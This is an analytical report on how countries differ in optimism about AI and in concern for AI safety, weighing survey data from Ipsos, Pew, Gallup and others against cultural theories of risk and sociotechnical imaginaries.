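# National Cultures of Techno-Optimism and Attitudes to AI Safety

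## Techno-optimism, AI safety and what links them

Techno-optimism is the belief that new technology will, on the whole, make life better and should be welcomed. Countries differ widely in how many of their people believe this about artificial intelligence (AI). They also differ in how seriously their governments, scientists and companies take the risk of AI doing enormous harm. An obvious guess is that the more hopeful a country is about AI, the less it guards against that harm.

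The two leading AI powers don't fit the guess that optimism about technology goes with less worry about AI. The United States has produced the loudest pro-technology ideologies, yet its public is among the most worried. *The British reserve* (2026), by the polling company Ipsos, counts it among the more anxious English-speaking countries. China's public is among the most hopeful, which fits the pattern that Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found across Asia and Latin America. But Chinese officials talk openly about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

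### The terms

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher cites Jeff Bezos as a classic example of a techno-optimist. Asked about climate change in 2019, Bezos, then head of Amazon, said that "you can invent your way out of any box". Danaher uses the term for a cluster of views that differ on how good things can get, how certain that is, and how much technology contributes. Weak optimists think a good future is possible with effort and luck, while strong optimists think it is bound to come.

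Danaher also requires an optimist to believe that good prevails over bad, so mere improvement is not enough. If everyone got an extra ice cream each week but the world stayed wretched, that would be an improvement but no ground for optimism. Pollsters set a lower bar. Ipsos asks whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and both a mild optimist and someone who expects paradise would say yes. An "optimistic country" in a survey may therefore be optimistic only in a modest sense.

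Someone can think AI will probably turn out well and still consider the chance of disaster too high to go ahead. That person is not a techno-optimist about AI, because their view doesn't meet the "should be welcomed" part of the definition.

Techno-utopianism is the stronger belief that technology can bring about an ideal or radically transformed society. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) treats that line as more a moral claim than a forecast, because the line presents those who build such a future as acting for humanity rather than for a company.

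Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and limited intelligence. *Transhumanist Values*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), mentions adherents who arrange to have their bodies frozen at death in the hope of later revival, a practice called cryonic suspension.

Accelerationism is the view that technological change should be sped up rather than restrained. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen defined it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Axios covered in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). Since 2022, its pro-AI form has been called effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

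AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, mainly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. For example, a government laboratory is doing AI safety work when it checks whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes the gravest of these harms: mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control.

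The same person can hold more than one of these outlooks, and it is easy to move from one to another. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" argues for accelerationism, but many optimists want some restraint on technological development. Bostrom wrote that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism".

### Public mood, elite discourse and institutions

A country can take AI risk seriously at three levels: public mood, elite discourse and institutions. Public mood is what ordinary people feel and want, which surveys roughly measure. Elite discourse is what scientists, officials, executives and leading commentators say and write in public. Institutions are the laws, regulators and AI safety institutes (state-backed bodies that test advanced systems or study their risks). A country can be receptive, meaning willing to treat AI risk as real and act on it, at one level but not at another.

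Governments and experts often see technology differently from the public. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling point out in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy* that states have often misread what their publics want from technology. Governments promoted nuclear power and biotechnology as heavily as anything in the twentieth century, and both met widespread resistance. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that experts and the general public have very different expectations for AI's future, with wide gaps on jobs, the economy and healthcare.

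A high score for excitement about AI also doesn't mean a low score for worry. Ipsos finds almost equal numbers of people excited and nervous, and many people are both. This fits the Finnish researcher Johanna Ahola-Launonen's argument, described in Aalto University's *What counts as rational in debates about technology is political*, that optimistic and pessimistic outlooks can coexist in one person and shift with the setting.

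A worse problem is that most surveys of attitudes to AI don't cover the risk of human extinction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published since 2011, with 28.3% of the papers on the United States and 8.4% on China. People tended to accept AI that helps doctors and to distrust AI that watches or judges them. Almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most mental tasks. A survey showing that people in China like AI products is therefore little evidence of what they think about extinction risk.

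### Shared pictures of the future

Science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other, offers one account of how culture could matter. A sociotechnical imaginary is a picture of a desirable future through technology that a society shares and its institutions support. In their early proposal, Jasanoff and colleagues wrote of "imagined forms of social life and social order" built around scientific and technological projects. An imaginary describes a future that people think they can reach and presents it as one they should pursue. It then guides public spending, the design of the technology and decisions about who shares in its benefits.

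The founding case is nuclear power. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compared the United States with South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape control and therefore needed containment. South Korea's vision was "atoms for development", with the reactor as a tool for building the nation. The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Both states wanted nuclear power, but they differed in the purpose they gave it and in how danger figured in their accounts of it. A simple measure of optimism would have missed these differences.

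A South Korean case shows how such a picture can affect the public. In 2005 the scientist Hwang Woo-suk announced a stem cell breakthrough that turned out to rest on fabricated results. Afterwards, in one poll, nearly 70% of South Koreans still wanted to give Hwang's team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to clone human embryos. Jasanoff and colleagues argue that people interpreted the affair in light of their hope of securing the nation's economic future, rather than being ignorant of the fraud. This is a single poll, and the support was conditional on the team having the technology, but it does show national ambition surviving the exposure of the fraud.

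*Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015) tightened the definition of imaginaries to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (quoted in a review by the British Society for Literature and Science, 2017). According to Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, the book also extended the idea from nations to smaller groups such as companies and social movements. This matters for AI because, under the wider definition, a firm in San Francisco can have an imaginary that most Americans don't share.

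Scholars have since applied the idea to AI policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They argue that such visions make it hard for a country to change course, because investments have to earn returns and promises have to be kept. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts China's national AI plan, which ties the technology to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", with the American AI Bill of Rights of 2022 and the European Union's AI Act, which start from possible harms.

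The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. The Western documents are largely about rights, not catastrophic risks, and a government that wants AI for national strength has its own reason to fear losing control of it. Another general weakness of the method is that a scholar who already knows what a country did can usually find a vision in its documents that fits. The idea explains more when the vision predates the policy.

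### The cultural theory of risk

The rival account starts from danger. In *Risk and Culture* (University of California Press, 1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that every group faces more hazards than it can attend to and so has to choose among them. In one of their examples, retold in the New York Review of Books that September, a people in Zaire suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for concern.

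On this theory, people select which dangers to fear in ways that protect their way of life. If members of a group believe that breaking its norms endangers everyone, they can blame the rule-breaker. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan divides the argument into two claims: that particular sets of fears suit particular ways of life, and that people tend to adopt the fears that support their own.

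The ways of life differ on two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves. "Grid" is how far rank and fixed roles govern who may do what. Individualists (weak group) can be expected to dismiss technological risk, because acknowledging it would bring limits on commerce. Hierarchists (high grid) can be expected to do the same, because talk of danger implies that those in charge are incompetent. People who combine equality with strong solidarity already dislike big industry, so they find warnings about technology easy to believe.

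Andreessen's manifesto fits this theory well. As 404 Media reported, it lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a decades-long campaign against technology and life. The theory fits the alarmed side less well. Douglas and Wildavsky placed alarm on the "border" of society, among protest groups, and complacency at the "center", among those in power, but some of the loudest warnings about frontier AI come from the people building it.

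The New York Review of Books had earlier objected that the book comes close to treating every danger as a cultural product, when some pollution does make people ill. Kahan also reports that on early questionnaires one person could often score high on worldviews that are supposed to exclude each other, which leaves the theory with no clear prediction. Kahan's own scales do better, but the evidence for their reliability comes from American samples, and the questions cover things like "welfare cheats" and discrimination against whites, so it isn't obvious that they would sort people in Seoul or Riyadh.

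### One nation, several cultures

The main objection to talking about national cultures of risk comes from within cultural theory. In *An Outline of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Michael Thompson (1980) accepted that countries handle the same technological risk differently. But he argued that explaining this by broad national character ignores the polarised debate within each country.

Thompson instead proposes a small set of outlooks found in any society, each with its own sense of time. Entrepreneurs assume today's success will continue in the long run. Members of embattled egalitarian groups believe there will be no long run without radical change now. Bureaucrats, secure in an office that will outlast them, trust collective control and take a position between the two. These outlooks readily fit the accelerationist investor, the safety campaigner and the regulator, and none is specific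 to one country.

Later research supports this. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) builds on a study which found that American opinion about climate change looked like a smooth spread of views but contained distinct groups, and it predicts the same for opinion about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* cites Bakiner's analysis of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, which found competing imaginaries among the people and organisations that responded.

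If we accept Thompson's objection, national differences remain, but they are differences in how common each outlook is and, probably more important for policy, in which outlook officeholders and laboratory owners hold. "American techno-optimism" then refers to a faction with a great deal of money and reach, to which most Americans may not belong.

### Three hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that optimism makes people dismiss AI risk. Andreessen's manifesto states that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and anyone who believes this will think that caution causes deaths. If the dismissal hypothesis is right, optimists should rate catastrophe as less likely and want fewer rules than worried people of the same age and education in the same country. More optimistic countries should also have weaker safeguards. Enthusiasts who push for strict safety rules would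 be evidence against the hypothesis, especially if there are many of them.

Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asian countries are consistently both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. This seems to conflict with the idea that techno-optimism goes with less concern about AI safety, but it doesn't refute it, because people who trust the state to deal with a danger may feel free to ignore it themselves.

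Another possibility is that hope and alarm about AI both come from the belief that it could become very powerful. Someone who expects an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1960s idea of machines that keep improving themselves, has reason to take both paradise and extinction seriously, while someone who sees AI as ordinary software has little reason to expect either. Transhumanist writing contains both hope and alarm. Bostrom notes that 150,000 people die every day without access to life-changing enhancements, which is an argument for speed, but he also calls global security the most fundamental requirement of the transhumanist project. *The Transhumanist Declaration*, first drafted by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks in its 2009 version.

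These texts show that one person can hold both attitudes, but not that this is common. It would be common only if people who expect superhuman AI soon were overrepresented among both the enthusiastic and the frightened, and if countries where few people expect it had only mild enthusiasm and mild fear. The hypothesis would be weaker if elites with no transhumanist tradition came to fear loss of control independently, or if most alarm came from people who think AI is overhyped.

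The third hypothesis is that national optimism about AI may be a by-product of income, growth, trust in government or state messaging, and that inherited ideas have very little influence. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covered 30 countries, concluded that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks", though a link between national averages can have many causes. Better evidence for the hypothesis would be differences between countries that shrink once researchers account for growth and trust, or hope that fades when an economy stalls. A pair of countries alike in wealth, growth and trust whose attitudes to AI still differ in line with their intellectual traditions would be evidence against it. The effect of state messaging will be the hardest to isolate, since a government that delivers growth also tends to earn trust and publicise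 its success.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Growth might explain the public's mood while a common root explains disagreements among the elite. If the by-product account is right, however, dismissal would explain much less at the national level, because a country's optimism about AI would mostly reflect its economy and government. Statistics alone are unlikely to settle which explanations are right, because only a handful of countries build frontier AI and they differ in almost everything else. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from what particular people in each country believed and did.

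## How hope and worry about AI differ between countries

All three hypotheses depend on how hopeful each country's public is. The widest gaps between countries appear in the AI Monitor, a survey that Ipsos (2026) has run every year since 2022. In March and April 2026, Ipsos asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 85% agreed and in India 80%, compared with 67% in South Korea and 50% in Japan. Only 38% each in the United States and Britain agreed, and 34% in Canada.

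Two other statements were that these products make the respondent "nervous" and that they make the respondent "excited". People answer each one separately, so they can agree with both. The regional averages for 2026 were:

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

Excitement about AI varies much more between regions than nervousness does. Europeans are no more nervous than people in Asia and the Pacific but are far less excited, so Europe's low optimism scores reflect a lack of excitement more than unusual fear. North Americans are both the least excited and the most nervous.

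Some countries don't follow their region. In India 63% of respondents are nervous about AI, almost the North American figure, although four in five see more benefits than drawbacks. In Japan only 31% are nervous, although just half see more benefits. A single scale from optimism to pessimism can't describe both countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also shows that excitement and nervousness did not align closely across countries in Ipsos' 2025 survey. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous.

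Nervousness about AI in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by two. This is only weak evidence against the dismissal hypothesis. Hope did not keep worry down, but the survey statement doesn't specify a danger, so someone afraid of losing a clerical job gives the same answer as someone afraid of human extinction.

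### Weighing concern against excitement

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and 5,023 Americans that June. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned about AI, 16% were mainly excited and 42% felt both equally. More people were mainly concerned than mainly excited in every country except Israel and South Korea. Israel had the highest share of people who were mainly excited, at 29%.

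The next table puts these answers beside Ipsos' 2026 figures for benefits and drawbacks.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks, 2026 | Mainly concerned, 2025 | Equally both, 2025 | Mainly excited, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 85% | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| India | 80% | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 67% | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| Japan | 50% | 28% | 55% | 16% |
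| United States | 38% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Britain | 38% | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Canada | 34% | 45% | 45% | 9% |

The Ipsos and Pew surveys show the same broad division. The three English-speaking countries have the smallest shares of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI and the largest shares who are mainly concerned, while the Asian countries show the reverse. Only 16% of South Koreans are mainly concerned, the lowest share recorded, but another 61% are as concerned as they are excited. Britain and the United States tie on Ipsos' statement but are 11 points apart on Pew's question.

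India is the strangest case, with 80% seeing more benefits in one survey and 16% mainly excited in the other. Part of the reason is that 26% of Indians gave Pew no answer. Only 46% had heard or read even a little about AI, but 74% said how it makes them feel, so more than a quarter of the sample expressed a feeling about something they had not reported hearing of. These answers could easily change with the wording of the question or a few months of news.

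Pew's September 2026 survey covered 37 countries and focused more on the economy. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported pessimism about jobs and inequality, growing awareness of AI, and growing concern in some places. Concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. People there were also more likely than people in middle-income countries to expect job losses (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). Americans were the third most pessimistic public, with 71% expecting fewer jobs (TechSpot, 2026, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*).

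People who otherwise like AI are less hopeful about its effect on jobs, so a country can look hopeful or worried depending on whether pollsters ask about convenience or work. In Ipsos' 2025 survey, as Stanford HAI reports, 56% of people worldwide and 78% in China thought AI would help them get things done faster. Only 40% worldwide and 33% in the United States thought it would make their own job better. Respondents were also less sure that AI would help their country's economy or job market.

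### Why Gallup found more hope than Pew

Five days after Pew published its 2026 results, the American polling company Gallup published very different ones. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in Western countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37.

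Much of the disagreement in survey results probably comes from the questions. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025. Gallup first asked whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried" about the future, and many refused to choose. An Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African was proud of using ChatGPT as the fifteenth employee of his company but also feared that AI would kill people. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

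Asking about positive and negative feelings separately lets people with mixed feelings count on both sides, but that alone doesn't explain the difference between Pew's result and Gallup's. In a group of 100 people matching Pew's medians, 34 would be mainly concerned, 16 mainly excited and 42 equally both. If all 42 reported both positive and negative feelings, the totals would be 58 positive and 76 negative. Positive answers would outnumber negative ones only if many of the mainly concerned also reported a positive feeling. If 24 of those 34 did so, and 5 of the 16 mainly excited reported a negative feeling, the totals would be 82 positive and 81 negative.

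The wording of the surveys makes it plausible that many people who worry about AI also feel good about it. Excitement is a stronger feeling than concern, so someone who enjoys using a chatbot and has read about layoffs may well tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited, then tell Gallup that AI makes them happy.

The two organisations also prompt people to think of different things when asking about AI. Gallup found in test interviews that an abstract definition of AI confused participants, so its interviewers describe AI as something that writes text, makes images and answers questions, and they name tools familiar in each country. These are mostly pleasant uses, and they leave out the use of AI to monitor and judge people, which people distrusted in Biały and colleagues' review. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, is Gallup's partner in the project, but the participants' confusion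 is an ordinary reason for the wording.

Gallup skips the attitude questions for anyone who has never heard of AI. In a country like India, this could remove a large share of the sample, and the people who remain are more likely to have used a chatbot.

The mix of countries also matters, because 16 of Pew's 25 countries in 2025 were high-income, which pulls its median towards worry. This can't explain the whole difference, since Gallup's list also includes Western countries where people are anxious, yet positive feelings led in all but three of its 37 countries. People didn't obviously become more optimistic between the two surveys either, since Pew found concern growing in some places in 2026.

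Ipsos' American results show how much the answer options can matter within a single country. As noted above, 38% of Americans agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also reports a question about AI's impact on society today that let people answer that it was mixed. A majority chose that answer, while 35% called the impact negative and only 10% called it positive. The two questions also differ in subject, so the answer options don't explain the whole 28-point gap between 38% and 10%. Still, a headline calling a country "optimistic" or "pessimistic" is hard to interpret without knowing which question people were asked.

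People are also more hopeful for themselves than for their country. In 25 of Gallup's 37 countries, majorities of those aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 thought it would be good for their country. A British participant in the test interviews was "not so worried" for themselves but worried about jobs for people early in their careers.

Comparing countries within one survey is much more reliable than comparing levels of hope or worry across two surveys. The ordering of countries is fairly consistent, since Ipsos, Pew and Gallup all found more worry in Western countries, or in rich ones, than elsewhere.

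### Who the pollsters reach

Few figures exist for China, so they need particular care. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries did not include mainland China. Ipsos covers it, but Stanford HAI warns that the 2025 Chinese data it received from Ipsos may not appear in Ipsos's published reports.

The other large survey with Chinese respondents is about trust in AI at work. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. They asked employees whether they rely on AI's output when making decisions and whether they are comfortable sharing the information AI tools need. Worldwide, 58% of employees used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, and 53% trusted it for work. Use was above 80% in China, India, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half of employees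 used it regularly, and between 40% and 48% trusted it.

Online surveys like this one tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people in poorer countries, and the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. Stanford HAI also points out that the results conflict with data on whole populations, which show more AI use in richer countries. The obvious explanation is that the survey reached well-connected office workers in Lagos and Mumbai and missed most of their compatriots. The Melbourne researchers reply that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. These controls reduce the problem, but a Nigerian graduate who answers online surveys may still differ from one who doesn't.

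Ipsos also interviews most of its respondents online. Using Pew's survey data, Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about AI, while people with less education are generally more concerned. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. An online panel in India that has too few older, poorer and less connected people will therefore look too hopeful. The bias is smaller in Canada, where almost everyone is online, so Ipsos' 46-point gap between the two countries is probably too wide.

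The gap remains with better sampling, however. Pew interviewed Indians face to face and Canadians by phone, and found that 19% of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 45% of Canadians.

Surveys disagree about Brazil. Pew's face-to-face interviews put it among the most worried countries, with 48% mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited, almost the same as the United States. The polling firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. Brazil was the fourth most positive country, after Nigeria, Vietnam and India, as reported by GZERO Media (2026). The United States and Canada were the most negative, which is consistent with Pew's findings for North America.

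### Yes-saying and caution

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, a habit researchers call acquiescence. It is more common in some countries than in others, and it can affect answers to Ipsos' questions because of their format. Acquiescence would produce high scores for both hope and worry, as in India, while reluctance to agree would produce low scores for both, as in Japan. Genuine mixed feelings would produce the same pattern.

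A habit of agreeing should raise both answers, so subtracting one from the other is a crude check on its effect. The share seeing more benefits exceeds the share who are nervous by 17 points in India and 19 points in Japan. These differences are nearly the same, so much of the 30-point gap between the two countries on benefits may come from how readily people say yes.

The regional pattern also holds under the same check. Excitement exceeds nervousness by 12 points in Asia-Pacific and 9 in Latin America, while nervousness exceeds excitement by 11 in Europe and 36 in North America. A general habit of agreeing or disagreeing can't explain the North American result, because people there agree with one statement and reject the other. Pew's question avoids this problem because it offers no statement to agree with, and answers to it also show that Americans are far more concerned than Indians or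 Japanese.

Censorship can also distort survey answers. People in China or the Gulf may doubt that a survey is anonymous and give the safe answer, which is to praise a technology the state promotes. Others may answer honestly but have seen little criticism of the technology because their news is filtered. Subtracting worry from hope won't correct for either effect, since a cautious respondent would exaggerate hope and hide worry.

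Some indirect evidence suggests that caution isn't the main reason for China's scores. In 2025 Indonesians were about as excited as the Chinese, and more than 80% of people in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to profoundly change their lives within three to five years, even though these countries control speech to very different degrees. Fear of the authorities also probably affects answers about AI products less than answers about whether the government can regulate them. This evidence doesn't measure how many of the 85% were being careful, and the true share could be noticeably lower.

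### Differences inside one country

National averages can also hide differences as large as those between countries. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, drawing the experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences. In the results, which Stanford HAI reproduces, 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. The figures were 84% and 44% for medical care, and 69% and 21% for the economy.

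The 50-point gap between American AI experts and the American public on jobs is slightly larger than the 47-point gap between China and the United States on Ipsos' statement about benefits. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it supports Thompson's objection to explaining attitudes by national character. The experts' views seem closer to those of the Chinese public than to those of other Americans, at least about AI's everyday effects. The experts and the American public differ less on elections and personal relationships, where few in either group expect AI to do good.

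### Changes since 2022

In Ipsos' international averages, which Stanford HAI collects, the share of people who say AI products make them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The share who see more benefits than drawbacks rose more gradually, from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. Ipsos changes its list of countries over time, so changes of a point or two mean little, but a 13-point rise is hard to attribute to the list alone.

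Pew Research Center found the same jump in the United States with a different question. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The share who were mainly excited fell from 15% in 2022 to 10% in 2023 and reached 9% in June 2026.

The most likely cause of the sudden rise in worry is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which gave many people their first direct experience of a capable AI system. Inherited ideas about technology can't explain the rise, because they don't change in a year. They might help explain why the order of countries has changed so little. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and nine in China, but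 Germany and France remained below parts of Asia and Latin America.

Hope then slipped in 2026. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos covered in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. But across all the countries, 54% said AI had already profoundly changed their daily lives, up from 49% in 2022.

In the United States, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI became less positive in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Pew found the same shift in views about work. The share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026, while among those aged 65 and over it rose only from 58% to 63%. Young adults tended to be more enthusiastic about AI than older adults across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, so AI may be losing support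 among the Americans who would otherwise be most likely to welcome it.

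## Who fears catastrophe and who wants safety rules

Ipsos' statement about benefits and drawbacks doesn't measure receptiveness to AI safety. It covers products and services people can already buy, while the worst risks come from the most capable systems. Someone who gets good medical advice from a chatbot, but sees a 5% chance that a later system will kill everyone, can agree with the statement and still want strict testing. Someone who is annoyed by fake videos but thinks extinction is science fiction will probably disagree with the statement and see little point in strict testing. Ipsos would record the first person as the optimist, although that person is more receptive to AI safety.

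When surveys ask directly about rules, people in hopeful countries also say they want them. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which draws on the 47-country survey with KPMG, reports that 70% of people think AI needs regulation, including a majority in almost every country. In emerging economies, half of respondents said that the benefits outweigh the risks. But people can tell a pollster that regulation is needed without giving anything up, so a harder test is to make them choose between safety and something else they might want.

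### Choosing between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such a test in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. One pair of proposals looked like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
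| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where the rules apply | National level | International level |

A person who picks the first proposal might care about safety, distrust technology firms or dislike international rules, and one choice isn't enough to tell which. But each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, with a new random mix of features every time. Safety and innovation proposals therefore each came from governments about as often as from firms. The other features cancel out when Lundgren and Tallberg compare all the safety proposals with all the innovation proposals.

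People chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference for safety a little, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. Judging from these figures, about six in ten people chose safety when the purposes differed. People also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as large.

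The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. People in China also leaned towards safety, but not by a statistically significant margin. If they had no preference, chance would produce a margin at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.072), and researchers usually require less than 5%.

That is weak evidence that the Chinese public is indifferent. Lundgren and Tallberg give extra weight to people whom online panels tend to miss, and without those weights the preference for safety is significant in China. It is still clearly smaller there than in the West, and careless answering doesn't explain the difference. Random clicking shrinks any measured preference, but only 31% of Chinese respondents failed the attention check, a smaller share than in any other country except South Africa. In India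 53% failed, so random answers may partly explain why the preference looks weak there.

Chinese respondents cared more about who makes the rules. Of the seven publics, they had the strongest preference for government authority, and they favoured national over international regulation. They most liked proposals for national rules made by the government, whether the purpose was safety or innovation.

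"Safety" in this experiment meant protection from AI harms in general, so people thinking about job losses or police surveillance could choose it without considering human extinction.

### Support for regulation

Before showing the proposals, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was highest in China, at 5.59, followed by Britain at 5.54 and the United States at 5.40. India was lowest at 4.77, still above the midpoint of 4.

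China's first place calls for caution, because Chinese respondents gave higher ratings than anyone else to every kind of proposal, including those meant to promote innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to how people in different countries use rating scales. After they adjust for age, education, income and attitudes to AI, the Chinese average is about 0.3 points below the British average and level with the American one. Even so, there is no sign that the Chinese public opposes rules because it likes the technology.

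People who saw AI as a risk wanted regulation more than those who saw it as an opportunity, and they gave safety more weight when choosing between proposals. Trust in government made no difference to support for regulation. Trust might reduce support by making people feel free to ignore the danger, but it could also make regulation more attractive, and the two effects could cancel out.

Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker preference for safety among elite respondents, whom they defined as people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. The preference was 8.5 points smaller in this group than among people with none of these, although elite respondents were also keener on government authority over technology firms.

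This comparison calls for caution because Lundgren and Tallberg didn't plan it in advance and it pools all seven countries. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample, compared with about 13% in Germany, Britain and the United States. The elite group may therefore contain more people from the two countries where the preference for safety is weakest. The group also consists of well-paid professionals in general, few of whom will be the scientists, officials and executives who shape AI policy.

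### Extinction and loss of control

Few people in the West rank AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov asked people in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States to pick the three most likely causes from a list. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

The same countries differed widely in optimism. In Spain, 49% expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 25–28% in the four English-speaking countries. The share worried about extinction varied by at most seven percentage points across countries, though shares this low leave little room for large gaps.

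A top-three list measures how people rank AI against other dangers, not how dangerous they think it is. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction from AI will leave it off the list if nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic each seem more likely to cause it.

Agreement is very different when AI is the only danger in the question. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in early 2026 and asked how far they agreed that "unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity". On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 5.65 in France, 5.60 in Britain and 5.03 in Germany. The lower German score may be due to the stronger wording of the German version, which stated that uncontrolled development *will* be an existential threat.

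On average, all three publics also slightly agreed that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats, with scores of 4.12 in France, 4.24 in Britain and 4.15 in Germany. Fear of catastrophe and hope about AI therefore coexist in these countries, although the averages can't show whether the same people hold both views.

In Public First's 15-country poll, published in June 2026, just over a third of respondents ranked AI development among their main concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). Loss of human control over advanced systems was among the most common fears about AI, along with unemployment and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

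People in the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by those in France, Britain and Germany. In the United States, 31% expected AI to make society better and 40% expected it to make society worse, a reversal from 2024 (Dahlkamp 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). In India and Singapore, the belief that AI will benefit society is widespread and has lasted.

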